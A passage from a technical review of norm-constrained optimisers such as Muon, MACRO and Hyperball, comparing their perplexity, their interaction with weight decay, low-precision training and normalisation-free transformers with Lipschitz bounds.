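| Muon with Hyperball, spectral variant | Spectral | 20.63 | 15.33 | 12.88 |
| MACRO | Frobenius | 20.58 | 15.29 | 12.85 |
| MACRO | Spectral | 20.50 | 15.30 | 12.90 |
| Spectral-sphere optimiser | Spectral | 20.59 | 15.32 | Not run |

Every constrained method in the table had a lower perplexity than Muon at every size. The two MACRO variants differed by at most 0.08, so fixing a norm mattered more than which norm was fixed. The paper's text states that the Frobenius version was better at all three sizes, but the figures put the spectral version ahead at 240 million weights.

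A likely reason is that Frobenius control also limited the spectral norm. Wen and colleagues suggest checking the stable rank, since a high value means that no single direction dominates and the two norms rise and fall together. An and colleagues tracked an equivalent ratio and found that it stayed moderate throughout training. The case for a spectral constraint would be stronger if one direction came to dominate a model's matrices.

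### Whether weight decay still matters under a constraint

The optimisers above drop weight decay on the constrained matrices, although Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, argues that a constraint doesn't make decay redundant. Whether it does depends on the kind of constraint. If the program rescales W to a fixed norm after every step, decay and rescaling combine to

R × N((1 − ηλ)W − ηR × N(u)) = R × N(W − η/(1 − ηλ) × R × N(u))

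The two sides are equal because N does not depend on the overall scale. Decay only multiplies the learning rate by 1/(1 − ηλ), an increase of about 0.1% for η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. When An and colleagues added decay to MACRO, the validation loss changed by at most 0.001.

Under a norm-ball constraint, weight decay has its ordinary effect on matrices inside the ball, and with clipping it shrinks the singular values that the clip leaves unchanged. Decay would also matter in Zhao's optimiser, Muon++, which makes every update orthogonal to u1 and v1. This keeps σ1 fixed without rescaling as long as the step is no larger than the gap between σ1 and σ2. For σ1 = 1 and σ2 = 0.2, steps of up to 0.8 leave σ1 unchanged. In very wide matrices the gap nearly vanishes, so Zhao adds a rescaling step for them.

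Fixed norms also help in training with low-precision weights. The 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than roughly 0.2–0.4% of a weight, depending on its value. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, weight decay changes each weight by only 0.1% per step, so rounding cancels it. An and colleagues observed this with Muon. One key matrix grew to a Frobenius norm of about 129 while its updates had a norm of about 0.32, so rounding began to cancel the updates too. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit weights raised Muon's validation loss by 1.15 and 0.94 in two models, but MACRO's by at most 0.05.

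### Transformers without normalisation layers

If norm constraints and normalisation layers have overlapping effects, a constraint should matter more when the layers are missing. An and colleagues removed the learned RMSNorm layers from a model of 330 million weights, keeping a few normalisation steps without learned gains. Muon diverged at the highest of five learning rates, while both versions of MACRO trained at all five. The best losses were 2.813 for Muon, 2.758 for MACRO with the Frobenius norm and 2.739 for MACRO with the spectral norm. These gaps are several times larger than in the standard architecture, where MACRO's loss was lower than Muon's by about 0.01 or less.

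Newhouse and colleagues removed normalisation entirely because they wanted a Lipschitz bound for the whole transformer. Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies queries by keys, which both depend on the input. They divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of by √d, which keeps attention 1-Lipschitz as long as its inputs have a root-mean-square size of 1. For larger inputs, they first bounded the size of each layer's activations, then used that to bound the sensitivity of the next layer. They also replaced each residual sum with the weighted average described earlier.

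They began with the sweep of 2,400 small classifiers and transformers mentioned earlier. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, and the transformers, with 2 million weights each, on Shakespeare's text. For each optimiser and constraint, they plotted the best validation loss at each level of the Lipschitz bound. Plotting only the best run favours methods with more settings to vary, but Muon's advantage over AdamW held on both tasks, and with projection onto a spectral sphere as well as with weight decay. With Muon, the spectral soft cap and the projection reached the lowest loss at a given bound. With AdamW, only the spectral hammer, which does not guarantee a bound, was competitive.

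On Shakespeare text, a transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may be poorly tuned. The baseline also used AdamW and a larger network.

They then trained transformers with 145 million weights on web text, starting from a heavily tuned public recipe. The table shows some of their results. The norms are in root-mean-square units, in which a matrix of norm 1 cannot raise the root-mean-square size of its input.

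| Model | Lipschitz bound | Tokens (billions) | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public recipe, with normalisation layers | None | 0.7 | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| No normalisation, no weight constraint | None | 0.7 | Diverged | – |
| No normalisation, weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2% | 14 |
| No normalisation, soft cap of 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 | 36.5% | 292 |
| No normalisation, weight norms up to 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 | 39.5% | 160 |

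The second row shows that the constraints kept training stable, since the same architecture failed without them. They took over one function of the normalisation layers, but matching the recipe's accuracy required four times as many tokens, and the model with a meaningful bound of 10 was far less accurate.

A Lipschitz bound of 10^264 is too large to guarantee any robustness. It is this large because a feed-forward block with two matrices of norm 16 can enlarge a difference 256-fold, and these factors multiply across layers. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, however, the model's largest activation was 160, far below the worst case and almost a thousand times smaller than in the public recipe. Newhouse and colleagues hope that such small activations will make low-precision training easier, but they did not test whether the stability would last at larger scales.

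### Larger models

Training at the largest scales has used narrower constraints. MuonClip, which Moonshot AI introduced in 2025 for training models with a trillion weights, directly constrains the query and key matrices, as Newhouse and colleagues describe. This stops the attention scores from exploding, a failure that most of the network's matrices don't cause. Each score is a query multiplied by a key, so shrinking both matrices by 10% shrinks every score by 19%.

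The 2026 studies of full norm constraints used much smaller models. The largest run by Wen and colleagues had 8 billion weights and trained on 159 billion tokens. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings of both runs by hand, and the runs differed in optimiser as well as constraint. Xie and colleagues trained a mixture of experts with 8 billion weights, of which it uses about 1 billion for each token. The spectral-sphere optimiser had the lowest loss and spread the work most evenly among the experts, while routing was unstable with AdamW.

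### Regularisation or optimisation

A regulariser narrows the gap between training and validation loss, whereas a better optimiser lowers both. An and colleagues report both losses. At 1.2 billion weights, MACRO with a Frobenius constraint lowered the training loss from 2.577 to 2.563 compared with Muon, and the validation loss, calculated from the perplexities, by 0.011. At 240 million weights, the spectral version lowered both losses by 0.011. These gains come almost entirely from better optimisation. Validation loss was already slightly below training loss in all these runs, so there was no gap for a regulariser to close.

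The improvements in learning-rate transfer, stability and low-precision training also concern optimisation. Hyperball's lower loss floor in the 130-million-weight test could reflect better generalisation, since that model was trained on far more data than its size required. But the validation losses alone don't show whether generalisation or optimisation improved, and the gap was small.

In image classifiers with batch norm, optimisation effects are harder to separate from regularisation effects, because step size affects test accuracy. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* attributes the generalisation benefit of weight decay to the effective learning rate, so weight decay regularises through its effect on optimisation. Much of the gain Gouk and colleagues reported alongside batch norm may arise in the same way.

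Without normalisation layers, a tight bound limits the functions a network can represent. The 145-million-weight transformer with a bound of 10 could not fit the data well, so it got barely half the baseline's accuracy. Its validation loss was 5.05, against 3.28 for the baseline. A tight bound can help only where overfitting is a bigger problem than underfitting, as with small datasets.

Fine-tuning is one setting where language models learn from small datasets. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, on about 10 million words of systematically scrambled English. Their optimiser combined a Frobenius penalty, clipping of the singular values and a pull towards the original weights. It lowered test perplexity by 4% to 7% on six kinds of scrambled text, for example from 6.11 to 5.73 when a grammatical marker appeared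 four words after its verb. It also got as far in 200 steps as the original optimiser did in 500, so faster optimisation probably accounts for part of the gain.
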